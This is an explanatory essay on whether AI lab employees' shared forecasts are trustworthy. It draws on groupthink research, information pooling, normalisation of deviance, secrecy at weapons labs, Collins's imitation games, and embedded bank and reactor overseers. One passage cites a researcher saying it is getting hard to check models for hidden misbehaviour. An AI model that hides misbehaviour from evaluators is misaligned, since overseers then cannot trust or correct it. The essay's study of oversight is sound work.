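The believers may still be right. Anyone who had good reasons to expect fast progress in 2020 also had an obvious reason to work on it. But outsiders shouldn't treat the number of believers at a lab as evidence. They should look at the believers' arguments and how their earlier forecasts turned out.

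### Janis's theory of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971 to explain how able advisers had made disastrous decisions together. His cases included the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) sets out the full theory, in which certain conditions lead to symptoms that in turn lead to bad decisions.

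| Part of the theory | What Janis included |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A close-knit group, isolation, a leader who pushes a preferred option, no methodical procedure, similar backgrounds and beliefs, stress from a threat or a recent failure |
| Symptoms | Feeling invulnerable, explaining away warnings, certainty of the group's own morality, stereotypes of opponents, pressure on dissenters, self-censorship, an illusion that everyone agrees, members who shield the group from bad news |
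| Consequences | Few options considered, risks ignored once the group has chosen, little use of experts, no plan for failure |

Parts of this sound like a frontier lab, where people of similar age and training work under pressure from rivals on something they believe will change the world. But Janis said a few symptoms weren't enough, and he looked for practically all of them, along with the conditions and the consequences. He was also writing about urgent decisions under severe stress, which fits the weekend in 2023 when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman better than it fits a belief about AGI that engineers hold for years.

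Groupthink theory has also done badly in tests. In 2000 the management researcher Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions by having people role-play a decision. Two results were as predicted, and seven were significantly in the opposite direction. Aldag thinks the theory has remained popular because it is a good story.

Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, is more favorable to the theory but finds the same problem with its central idea, that close-knit groups are the ones at risk. Esser reviewed 11 laboratory studies in which researchers created close groups by, for example, putting friends together or telling members that their personalities matched. Closeness made little consistent difference. In one study, people who had worked together before censored themselves less than people who hadn't.

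The leader's behaviour mattered more. Groups whose leaders pushed for a particular answer usually considered fewer solutions and mentioned fewer facts. In one experiment, groups tended to go along with a leader who stated a preference early, although members agreed with that preference less in private.

Historical cases support the same conclusion. Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared accounts of ten political decisions with descriptions of what groupthink and careful deliberation should look like. Groupthink was associated with faulty organisation and procedures, but not with stress or closeness among group members. Historical cases are weak evidence on their own because researchers usually choose them for their disastrous outcomes and then look for signs of bad thinking.

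If these findings carry over to AI labs, how friendly the staff are matters less than whether they know the boss's opinion before they give their own. They usually do, because lab executives publish their forecasts. Staff would then express more doubt in an anonymous survey than in a meeting.

Pressure can also lead staff to understate AI's capabilities. Anthropic's follow-up questions about Opus 4.6 could have had this effect, because Anthropic sent them only to the employees whose answers implied more risk.

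### Facts that stay with one person

Experiments on how groups share information have held up much better. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. The rest of each description was neutral.

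In some groups, every student read all the facts. In others, each student saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. The four students in each of these groups still had all the facts between them, so they could have discovered A's merits by talking. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

When everyone had the full information, 83 percent of the groups chose A. When the information was divided, only seven of the 38 groups (18 percent) did, even though Stasser and Titus had told the students that their partners might know different things. Each of those seven groups included at least two people who already favoured A before the discussion. In one version, discussion increased support for B, the worse candidate, from 61 to 75 percent of the students.

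One reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose each person has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one person knows comes up 30 percent of the time. If all four know it, the chance that somebody mentions it is

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^4 \approx 0.76$$

People also tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer. Both effects keep the discussion close to what people already know or believe, even if everyone is honest and nobody feels pressure to agree.

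Many other researchers have found the same thing. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among their members. Experts make the same mistake. In *Diagnosing groups*, Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998) gave teams of three physicians two invented medical cases to diagnose. The teams were more likely to discuss facts that all three physicians had, and they discussed those facts earlier.

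A frontier lab divides information among its staff in much the same way, partly on purpose. One engineer may know that a model keeps failing at a certain kind of long task, while everyone has seen the chart of rising benchmark scores, and the chart will probably come up in more conversations. So the staff can together have better information than any outsider, while the opinion they share reflects only part of it.

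In *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (2009), Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups and found that teams did better when they shared more information. Teams shared more when the discussion was structured and when the task had an answer members could show was right. If the same pattern holds in labs, staff should pool what they know fairly well when fixing a training run and less well when discussing what AI will do by 2035.

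Secrecy inside a company could also make employees overconfident. *Making better decisions in groups*, a research review, describes how a financial bubble can grow because each trader thinks other buyers must know something. Each trader is being fairly reasonable, but perhaps nobody knows anything. An engineer who hears confident talk from a team whose work is secret could make the same inference, and that team could be drawing its confidence from everyone else.

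### What a thousand colleagues are worth

When people influence one another or rely on the same evidence, they tend to make the same mistakes. This reduces the value of asking more of them. If $n$ people are equally accurate and any two people's errors have a correlation of $\rho$, their average estimate is as good as the average of this many independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

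For a thousand colleagues with a correlation of 0.2, this gives

$$\frac{1000}{1 + 999 \times 0.2} \approx 5$$

So a thousand employees carry about as much information as five independent judges, and the first few employees supply most of it. Ten employees are equivalent to 3.6 independent judges and a hundred to 4.8, and adding more can never raise the figure above $1/\rho$, which is five. Ten employees and five independent outsiders of equal accuracy are together equivalent to 8.6 judges, more than all thousand employees provide.

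The assumption of equal accuracy understates how accurate insiders are on some questions. If the variance of an employee's error is only half that of an outsider's, a thousand employees are worth ten outsiders. Nobody knows the true correlation, though the organisers of forecasting surveys could estimate it if they recorded where people worked. The formula also concerns correlated errors, so it doesn't apply when employees agree because they are all right.

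### Getting used to warning signs

A group can also fail to react to evidence that all its members have seen. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied an example at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed safety rules, though she had initially suspected them of knowingly breaking the rules to stay on schedule.

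The engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals at all, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. They investigated, ran tests which suggested that a seal could survive much worse damage, and formally accepted the risk. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted and repeated the process. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable beside the previous one, so only someone looking at the whole series afresh was likely to see how far the standard had moved.

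On the night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued against flying in such cold weather. They had trouble proving their case because gas had also got past a seal on a warm day, and their own managers overruled them. People often describe the launch as groupthink, and Esser counts it as a confirmed case. Vaughan's explanation is that years of accepted damage had made another warning look ordinary to the people who had to judge it. This fits better because it doesn't require the doubters to have kept quiet.

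In an AI lab, this process would make staff too calm, whereas critics usually accuse them of being too excited. An engineer who sees a model break a rule might recall that last month's model did something similar without much harm. Staff could also stop noticing rapid progress, though this doesn't seem to have happened lately. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that recent breakthroughs at the two companies shocked their researchers.

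### Who doubts the most

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a different pattern among people who worked on nuclear missiles. For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), he interviewed 140 people, including guidance engineers, military officers and defence officials, and asked how anybody knew that the missiles would hit their targets. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how many assumptions went into them. Nobody had ever tested an American missile on the route over the North Pole that it would take in a war.

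MacKenzie summarised this in a sketch he called the certainty trough, a curve showing how much different groups doubt a technology. Its makers, on the left, have a fair amount of doubt. People who are committed to the technology but didn't produce the knowledge behind it, such as officers whose careers depend on the missile, come next and doubt it least. People who distrust the whole institution, or who back a rival technology, are on the far right and doubt it most.

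MacKenzie's certainty trough resembles Collins's remark that distance lends enchantment, but MacKenzie adds that confidence falls at a greater distance. In AI, investors, product managers and start-up founders who build on the models should be the most confident in the technology, while the researchers who train the models should be more hesitant.

The makers are unsure how their models work. Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*, from September 2026, notes that every frontier lab now has a team trying to work out what its own AI is doing. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that checking models for hidden misbehaviour was "starting to get really hard". But a researcher can be unsure why a model works and still be confident that the next one will be better. The trough suggests looking for doubt among the makers, but it doesn't show whether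 that doubt extends to the pace of progress.

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen's *Seductive Simulations?* (2005) questioned the left side of the curve. She observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists they worked with, and found that the modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see their models' flaws. Jonathan Gilligan, a reader commenting on the University of Colorado's *New Paper on Climate Contrarians by Myanna Lahsen*, summarized the modellers' position: they know that believing in their models is dangerous and try to resist it, not always successfully.

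Lahsen also found it hard to say who counted as a maker. People at several institutions build different parts of a climate model, so someone who writes the code for clouds is a user of the code for oceans. Work on a frontier model is divided in a similar way. An engineer who designs reinforcement learning tasks takes the pretrained model more or less on trust, and one who keeps the chips running may take nearly everything on trust. On most questions, most people at a lab could therefore be at the bottom of the trough, where doubt is lowest, even though outsiders regard them all as makers.

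### Life in a secret laboratory

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied how people who share a secret come to share other beliefs too. He arrived at Livermore in 1987 and spent two and a half years on the research. In a passage quoted in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets*, he says secrecy turned the scientists into a privileged but rather isolated elite and made them loyal to the group. They couldn't discuss their work even at home. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) mentions a woman who learned what her husband did only by sitting in on his interview with Gusterson.

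According to MIT News, Gusterson found that the weapons scientists were politically diverse and included liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War, so selection by political outlook doesn't explain what they had in common. They may still have selected themselves by their views on nuclear weapons, since someone who thought the weapons were indefensible would be unlikely to apply.

Gusterson thought that carrying out nuclear tests strengthened the scientists' belief in deterrence, the theory that having the weapons would stop anyone from using them. A successful test took great skill and left them feeling that competent people could control the weapons, and they extended this confidence to deterrence. But deterrence depends on how frightened governments behave, and a nuclear test provides no evidence about that. Similarly, an AI researcher who has seen every training run beat the last one could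 go from being confident about the next model to being confident about the world in 2035.

Livermore also shows how a staff's shared opinion can depend on its funding. Gusterson recalls in *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study) that in the late 1980s the laboratory insisted it could not guarantee old weapons without nuclear tests. Only one of its scientists, Ray Kidder, disagreed in public. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called in the directors of the weapons laboratories to argue their case against Kidder and two other physicists. On the second afternoon, one director volunteered that the laboratories could manage without tests if they got the same resources as before.

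They got $4.5 billion a year at first, and later more than $8 billion. Within a decade the laboratory had stopped saying that tests were essential and started saying that they weren't, and most of its staff had come to agree. The new lasers and supercomputers justified some of that confidence. But the director made the offer before anyone had built the machines, so experience with them can't have prompted it. Kidder later criticised the new programme too, because he wanted exact copies of proven weapons instead.

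The comparison with AI is limited because lab employees can talk to outsiders about most things, and their work often becomes a product within months. Weapons designers had no such contact. In the late 1980s, a young designer at Los Alamos complained to the writer Debra Rosenthal that his colleagues were "in a bubble, scientifically", with no outside reviewers to catch bad work.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, says he warned Henry Kissinger late in 1968 about how secrets affect a person's willingness to listen. Ellsberg was advising Kissinger, who was about to enter the government and receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above top secret. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reprints his account of the warning.

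Ellsberg predicted that Kissinger would feel exhilarated, and then foolish for having discussed these subjects for years without the secret information. After about two weeks of this, he would think that everyone without the information was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that secret reports are often wrong. In the meantime, whenever someone without clearances gave him advice, he would wonder what that person would say "if he knew what I know". This is such hard work that people give up and stop listening. Ellsberg had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

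This is one man's recollection, written down many years later, but the reasoning is persuasive. An insider is right to discount advice that a secret fact would overturn, but it is a mistake to discount everything else the adviser knows. An Anthropic engineer who has seen an unreleased model's test scores can ignore an outsider's guess about them, but the scores are no reason to ignore an economist who knows how slowly hospitals adopt software.

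AI labs' secrets should do less damage of this kind, because most of them come out sooner. Someone who is 2.5 months ahead of outsiders finds out fairly quickly whether the outsiders were wrong. If companies start keeping their best models to themselves for years, their staff will be closer to Kissinger's position.

### Outsiders conform too

Everything that could mislead people inside a lab has an equivalent outside. Academics told Field and colleagues that academia rewards doubt, and a critic who has built an audience by calling AI overhyped would have something to lose by changing sides. If sceptics are four times as likely as others to stay in academia, universities will fill with sceptics by the same arithmetic that filled a lab with believers.

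Outside experts can also gain from advising the government, so they are not necessarily disinterested. Matias (2026), in *Strange Stability*, reviews a history by Benjamin Wilson of the scientists who warned about nuclear war in the 1960s. In Wilson's account, experts who worked outside the weapons laboratories, at universities and think tanks, gained money and power by advising the government and campaigning for arms control.

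Doubt can be useful to people with very different aims. In MacKenzie's history, according to a course paper on MIT OpenCourseWare, people used uncertainty about missile accuracy to argue for crewed bombers, for cancelling the MX missile and for bigger warheads, among other things.

People inside a lab may also agree because they have looked at the same good evidence. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI really was speeding up the staff's research, though they may have exaggerated by how much. Superforecasters, who don't work in the same office or own the same shares, have also moved towards the labs' view of AI since 2022.

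### Dissent inside the labs

Employees do disagree with their companies, sometimes in public. In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies held important information about the abilities and risks of their systems and had only weak obligations to share it. They asked the companies to give staff a safe way to raise concerns and to stop using contracts to prevent criticism. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, so staff there could dissent but evidently felt it was risky.

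By November 2026 the disagreement had spread. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who told her that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

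OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic had delayed the training of one recent model to improve security.

Employees who argue against releasing a product could lower the value of their own shares, so money doesn't easily explain their opinion. It may still play a small part, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also makes it sound very capable, which investors might like. Mills doesn't give the proportion of staff who hold each view, and those who talk to a reporter are probably more worried than their colleagues.

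This dissent is good evidence that the labs don't suppress every disagreement. But both sides accept that the models are very powerful, and they disagree about what to do with them. The thirteen signatories of 2024 also took the prospect of advanced AI seriously, which is why they were worried. An employee who thinks progress is about to stall would be disputing a more basic belief, and neither the letter nor Mills's article mentions such an employee.

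Some lab employees do dissent openly. While at Meta, Yann LeCun repeatedly said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. His fame and seniority made this easier than it might be for a new engineer. We also can't assume that quiet employees agree. In *Secrecy, Whistleblowing*, Ellsberg points out that officials usually keep even secrets they know are unjustified, because they promised to and because their careers depend on it.

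### Telling knowledge from conformity

If lab employees' beliefs depended on their coworkers and shares, those beliefs should weaken after they leave, but Field and colleagues interviewed too few former employees to show whether this happens. Daniel Kokotajlo published a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress in 2021, before he worked at OpenAI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. Expecting to lose the money didn't change his view, and he still predicts rapid progress in his work at the AI Futures Project. Since he held this belief before he joined OpenAI, its money and culture can't have given it to him, but this also makes him a clear example of selection. Other former employees still have a financial stake in their forecasts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example,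 started an investment fund based on his.

Labs could separate selection from learning by asking new employees for dated forecasts on their first day and again a year later. If the forecasts barely change, the labs are full of believers because those are the people who apply. If the forecasts move towards the office average without becoming more accurate, the newcomers are conforming. The move would suggest that they had learned something about AI only if it also made their forecasts more accurate.

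Agreement between rival labs is evidence only to the extent that the labs make different mistakes. Pirtle and Meyer (2010) raised this problem in climate science, where researchers were reassured when several models agreed but didn't check how independent the models were. By the earlier formula, five hundred people at one lab, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, count as about five independent judges. Another five hundred at a second lab add about five more if their errors are unrelated to the first group's, but almost nothing if the correlation across the two labs is also 0.2.

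OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor pair for this purpose, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and people still move between the two. Google DeepMind in London and DeepSeek in Hangzhou would be a better pair. So far, even the American companies don't fully agree, since DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress around the time METR found one at Anthropic.

Secrecy within a lab also makes it possible to compare researchers with other staff. Recruiters and salespeople hear the same speeches and own the same shares as the researchers, but most of them never see unreleased results. If they are just as confident as the researchers about next year's models, the confidence probably comes from the speeches and the shares. If the researchers' forecasts shift when a big experiment succeeds or fails, and the salespeople's forecasts don't, the researchers are responding to evidence.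 A company could survey both groups in an afternoon, and the survey would be most informative after a failed experiment.

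## Can an outsider learn to judge like a specialist?

Regulators need to understand lab researchers' work to decide how far to believe them, but few regulators will ever have trained a frontier model. That lack of experience matters less if Collins and Evans are right that people can learn to make good technical judgements through conversation alone. They have tested this idea with a version of an old parlour game.

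### The imitation game

Alan Turing's test for machines grew out of this game. A judge sent written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tried to work out which was which, while the man answered as if he were the woman. Collins and Evans's group in Cardiff turned the test back into one for people. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes how the group used it with blind and sighted people.

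Three players sit apart and communicate by text message. The blind judge makes up questions, typically six to eight, and sends them to the other two players. One is also blind and answers honestly, while the other is sighted and pretends to be blind. The judge then says which is which, how confident they are, and why. In other rounds, the judge and the honest player are sighted, and a blind player pretends to see.

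Researchers can summarise many rounds with the identification ratio:

$$\text{identification ratio} = \frac{\text{right guesses} - \text{wrong guesses}}{\text{all guesses}}$$

If 20 judges guess and 15 are right, the ratio is (15 − 5)/20, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 means every judge spotted the pretender, and 0 means the judges did no better than chance.

Blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind, probably because blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people seldom talk with anyone who is blind. The group found the same pattern elsewhere, according to Cardiff University's *Publications*. Judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note by hearing it, could not pass as people who have it. Everyone hears talk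 about colour, but most people have little contact with the few who have perfect pitch. The failure with perfect pitch shows that judges can catch pretenders.

Arsal and colleagues point out weaknesses in the test on blindness. Some judges probably asked harder questions than others, and some people played several roles, but the analysis treated their results as independent. In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street, once honestly and once while pretending. Other people judged each description separately. The judges included sighted specialists who work in the education and rehabilitation of blind people, and whose position is a bit like a regulator's. This study also found evidence that people can acquire a group's tacit knowledge by spending time with its members.

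However, colour-blind people have a lifetime to learn how others talk about colour, while a regulator will have a few years at most. The best-known evidence that an adult can do something similar in a technical field comes from one man.

### Collins among the physicists

Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, when they were arguing about whether one of them, Joseph Weber, had detected the waves. He did 22 interviews in the 1970s. His long immersion began in the mid-1990s, as he recounts in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). For about ten years he went to nearly every conference and workshop in the field, and he spent more time with these physicists than with other sociologists. He talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He still couldn't do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

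In 2006 Collins tested what he had learned. A specialist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist answered them by email. Nine other specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. If the undecided judges count in the total, the identification ratio is −2/9, or about −0.22. Two firm guesses are too few to distinguish that from zero.

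In 2015, after several years of going to about one meeting a year, he took a harder test. A physicist at Cardiff wrote eight new questions, such as how a laser ten times as powerful would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. This time astronomers and social scientists answered too. Markers scored each anonymous answer from one (doesn't know the physics) to four (knows the physics), so the maximum was 32.

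| Who answered | Marks from specialists | From social scientists who knew Collins's work | From other social scientists | From Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored Collins almost as high as their own colleagues, and much higher than the astronomers, who worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists. The social scientists with no background in the subject could not tell who understood the physics, and gave everyone between 17 and 20. An official who has never spent time with AI researchers is probably in the same position, and may find a confident consultant as convincing as the engineer who trained the model.

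The samples are tiny, and Collins organised, took and reported the test himself. He later asked two physicists at another university to mark the answers, and one gave the specialists 25 but Collins only 19, about the same as the other outsiders. Collins found this puzzling and thought his style might have given him away. The marker may instead have noticed a gap in his understanding that the specialists missed.

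### Talking well and judging well

The organisers of the 2006 test banned mathematical questions, which made it easier for Collins. They also excluded personal questions, such as who had supervised the player's doctorate, and edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. In Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a reviewer of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise* objected to the ban on mathematics. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

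Collins and Evans reply that physicists aren't doing mathematics when they talk in meetings or judge grant proposals. Collins also asked physicists how much of the mathematics they had followed in the last paper they read, and concluded that it mattered less than people suppose. The astronomers' low marks in 2015 are a better defence against the objection that the questions were easy, but not against the more serious objection that conversation is the wrong thing to test.

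The same reviewer argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a fluent sociologist would, because experience of handling data and getting equipment to work matters more than fluency. None of these tests involved refereeing a paper, so they can't show whether the reviewer is right. A person could also pass by repeating what specialists say, without being able to judge a problem the specialists haven't discussed.

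The best evidence that Collins could do more than this is an argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of the American detector project LIGO. Collins and Evans reprint part of the transcript. LIGO was about to run detectors four kilometres long, and Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level they needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", a way of increasing the light in the detector that the full-sized version would need. It hadn't. He then asked whether the new arrangement could add noise that the prototype didn't have. Barish agreed that it could, but said this would be a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

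Collins had found a weak point in an expert's case while the question was still open, but he built on the arguments of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. When he later tried to work out principles of data analysis for himself, he got into another heated argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans call the attempt futile and perhaps misguided. His fluency seems to have been enough to question an argument, but not to construct one. This matters less for a regulator, who mostly has to question a company's case. But since Collins relied on a dissenter, the regulator should talk to the company's dissenters as well as its managers.

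Collins didn't think his performance gave him a right to overrule Barish, who was responsible for the decision. But he imagined a case in which gravitational waves caused cancer in people living near power lines. Scientists who have to get on with their work stop mentioning doubts they have decided to live with. A fluent outsider could raise those doubts again when lives depended on the answer. The physicists could keep their views on the physics but would have to tell officials how uncertain it was.

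### Is fluency without practice understanding?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can understand a practice without taking part in it. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human understanding depends on having a body and using it to deal with the world. His critics pointed to Madeleine, a patient described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Dreyfus and Evan Selinger answered that even Madeleine had a body with a front and a back, and that this was enough to give her a basis for language.

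Collins and Evans reply by distinguishing the group from the individual. If nobody could sit down, no language would have our idea of a chair, but someone who has never been able to sit can learn the idea from people who do. Collins and Evans ran their tests on blind people expecting to find a limit to this kind of learning, and were surprised when they didn't. They admit that Sacks's account is weak evidence, since he wrote it for another purpose. They also now think the strongest version of their claim needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

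Being near the work may help even if it isn't essential. Rodrigo Ribeiro studied interpreters who had helped a Japanese steel company pass its technology to a Brazilian one for more than 30 years. They had spent much of that time close to the steelmaking, and he concluded that this undoubtedly made it easier to learn. Collins and Evans object to some of his later work, arguing that people who are closer to the practice also hear more of the talk, so it is hard to tell which they learned from. Regulators don't have to settle this, because sitting with engineers during an experiment exposes them to both.

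Other critics say the concept is unclear. *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014) finds "substantial inconsistencies" in how Collins and Evans use it. Kathryn Plaisance and Eric Kennedy want a broader definition that would include anyone who can talk interestingly and productively with specialists, partly so that more people can contribute to science. Collins and Evans think this would let in too many people. Parents who blamed the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for their children's autism cared deeply about the question and had often read about it, but they hadn't spent time among the scientists who studied it.

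Collins and Evans suggest asking how long someone has spent talking with the core specialists and whether they could, in principle, pass an imitation game. They also ask whether the person can tell, without an explanation, which publications the specialists take seriously.

### Knowing what to ignore

Collins failed much of that last test himself. Late in 2010 a university physicist sent him a published paper arguing that LIGO could never work, because its light travelled through a vacuum. The paper looked professional to Collins. He asked a dozen gravitational-wave scientists what they would do with it, and reported their answers in *Rejecting knowledge claims*. Ten replied, and none intended to study it further. Eight had never heard of the journal, and nine didn't know of the author. Several noticed that the author mostly cited himself and a few papers from obscure journals. Others recognised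 a kind of attack on relativity that physicists had long ago stopped taking seriously.

Collins could use only this last clue. He hadn't heard of the journal or the author either, but he couldn't infer anything from that because he didn't know which journals and authors a physicist should know. An experienced physicist from another field looked the author up online and saw "no obvious red flags".

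Collins and Thorne (2026) return to this survey in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* and argue that scientists learn to make such judgements mainly through spoken conversation in small, closed groups of specialists. Even after 45 years around gravitational-wave physicists, Collins lacked the apprenticeship in physics as a whole that they all had. A regulator should therefore probably hire people with general training in machine learning and then give them long contact with frontier researchers, since neither seems to be enough alone.

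The physicists knew they might be ignoring an unknown Einstein, but they couldn't read everything. Someone who judges only by what is in print can make a much worse mistake. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, decided against providing pregnant women with AZT, a drug used to stop them passing HIV to their babies. He told members of parliament to read about its dangers on the internet. There they would have found what looked like a lively scientific dispute, although specialists hardly disagreed about short treatment during pregnancy.

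Collins and Thorne write mainly about language models. They say the models lack this kind of judgement because they learn from written text and have no access to the specialists' conversations. That is plausible for conversations that nobody records. They also argue that models seem to get cleverer because people write down more and better answers, not because the models reason better. This is hard to reconcile with the AI agents that Chen and colleagues set to work on alignment, which improved their methods by running experiments. Thorne is a computer scientist, but Collins spent decades talking with physicists, so by his own standard he is better placed to judge a claim about gravitational waves than one about AI.

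### How quickly the knowledge ages

The 2015 test also showed Collins that some of his knowledge was out of date. He had given himself 28 marks and the specialists only 23, so he went back over the answers. One question was why anyone would build a detector underground. Collins thought the main reason was to escape the changes in gravity that occur when wind alters the density of the air. The three physicists gave a different answer, and he was sure they were wrong. But physicists in the field had since decided that the effect of the air was small and that ripples in the ground were the serious problem. Collins's answer had been right ten years earlier, and he had seen no sign that this had changed.

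He could repair technical gaps like this with a short conversation, but losing touch with the people was worse. In the first two days after the detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he saved 104 emails by 45 people. He roughly knew 20 of them, but a few years earlier he would have known about 40. Without knowing who was careful and who was always proposing strange ideas, he often couldn't tell how seriously to take an email.

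AI moves faster than gravitational-wave physics did. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, then in two years they grow by a factor of

$$2^{24/3.6} \approx 100$$

A lab engineer who joined a regulator two years ago and then lost touch would have formed her instincts using models that could only complete tasks a hundredth as long as today's models can. She could correct some of this by using the new public models. She would find it harder to keep track of which researchers' claims deserve attention, especially since researchers often change jobs.

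Nobody has measured how long an official would need to become fluent in frontier AI. Someone trained in machine learning should need less than the ten years Collins spent, since he began without a physics degree. A regulator could measure this by having lab engineers write new questions each year and mark anonymous answers from its staff and from other engineers. If the staff's marks fell behind the engineers', the staff would need more time with the engineers. Some of that contact could be remote once they had got to know each other in person. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says that online meetings work reasonably well only when people already know each other.

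## Placing overseers inside companies: banks, reactors, aircraft and AI labs

Long contact with specialists is expensive, but American regulators have paid for it for decades. They keep examiners in the offices of the largest banks and inspectors at every nuclear power plant, and they let aircraft manufacturers' own engineers do much of the certifying. When Anthropic gave a team of outside evaluators desks and company equipment in October 2026, it cited bank examiners as the precedent. Overseers in these older industries learned a lot by being close to the work but often failed to act on what they knew.

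### Examiners in the banks

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what the New York Fed's bank supervisors had done wrong. Beim wrote in a confidential 2009 report that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, which made them look less hard for problems and follow up less forcefully. Staff also sought consensus, which watered down their conclusions. One told Beim, "Until I know what my boss thinks, I don't want to tell you." Another reported seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks of starting, referring to regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to share the outlook or interests of those it oversees.

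Beim advised the New York Fed to hire more outspoken people. In 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, and put her on its team at Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, the team discussed a deal that her senior colleague considered "legal but shady". An examiner suggested assuring Goldman that the team's questions weren't criticism, so that the bank would keep telling them about such deals. Examiners who rely on bankers to explain the bank have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

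The New York Fed fired Segarra after seven months. She said it was for refusing to soften her finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed rejected her account, and the courts dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds. Her recordings cover one team at one bank, so they can't show how common this deference was.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) has broader evidence. It compares how state and federal supervisors treated the same American banks, many of which they take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The state supervisors seemed to be lenient partly out of concern for the local economy, and there was no sign that they were hoping for jobs at the banks. So an overseer can go easy on a company without a corrupt motive.

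Regulators often move examiners between banks to keep them independent, but regulators can lose knowledge of a bank this way. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that New York Fed staff had recognised the risks in that part of the bank and planned to examine it, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 then replaced much of the team, which lost a good deal of its knowledge of the trading unit.

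Even a clear warning may not prevent a failure. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

### Inspectors at the reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s, and extended the programme after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Each site normally has at least two inspectors, who walk around the plant, attend its daily meetings and read its records of faults.

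US federal rules give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees" at nuclear plants. The operator must provide them with an office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. The commission publishes the inspectors' reports, and an operator can't end their access while it keeps its licence. Inspectors normally leave a site after seven years at most, and they may not own shares in the companies they regulate.

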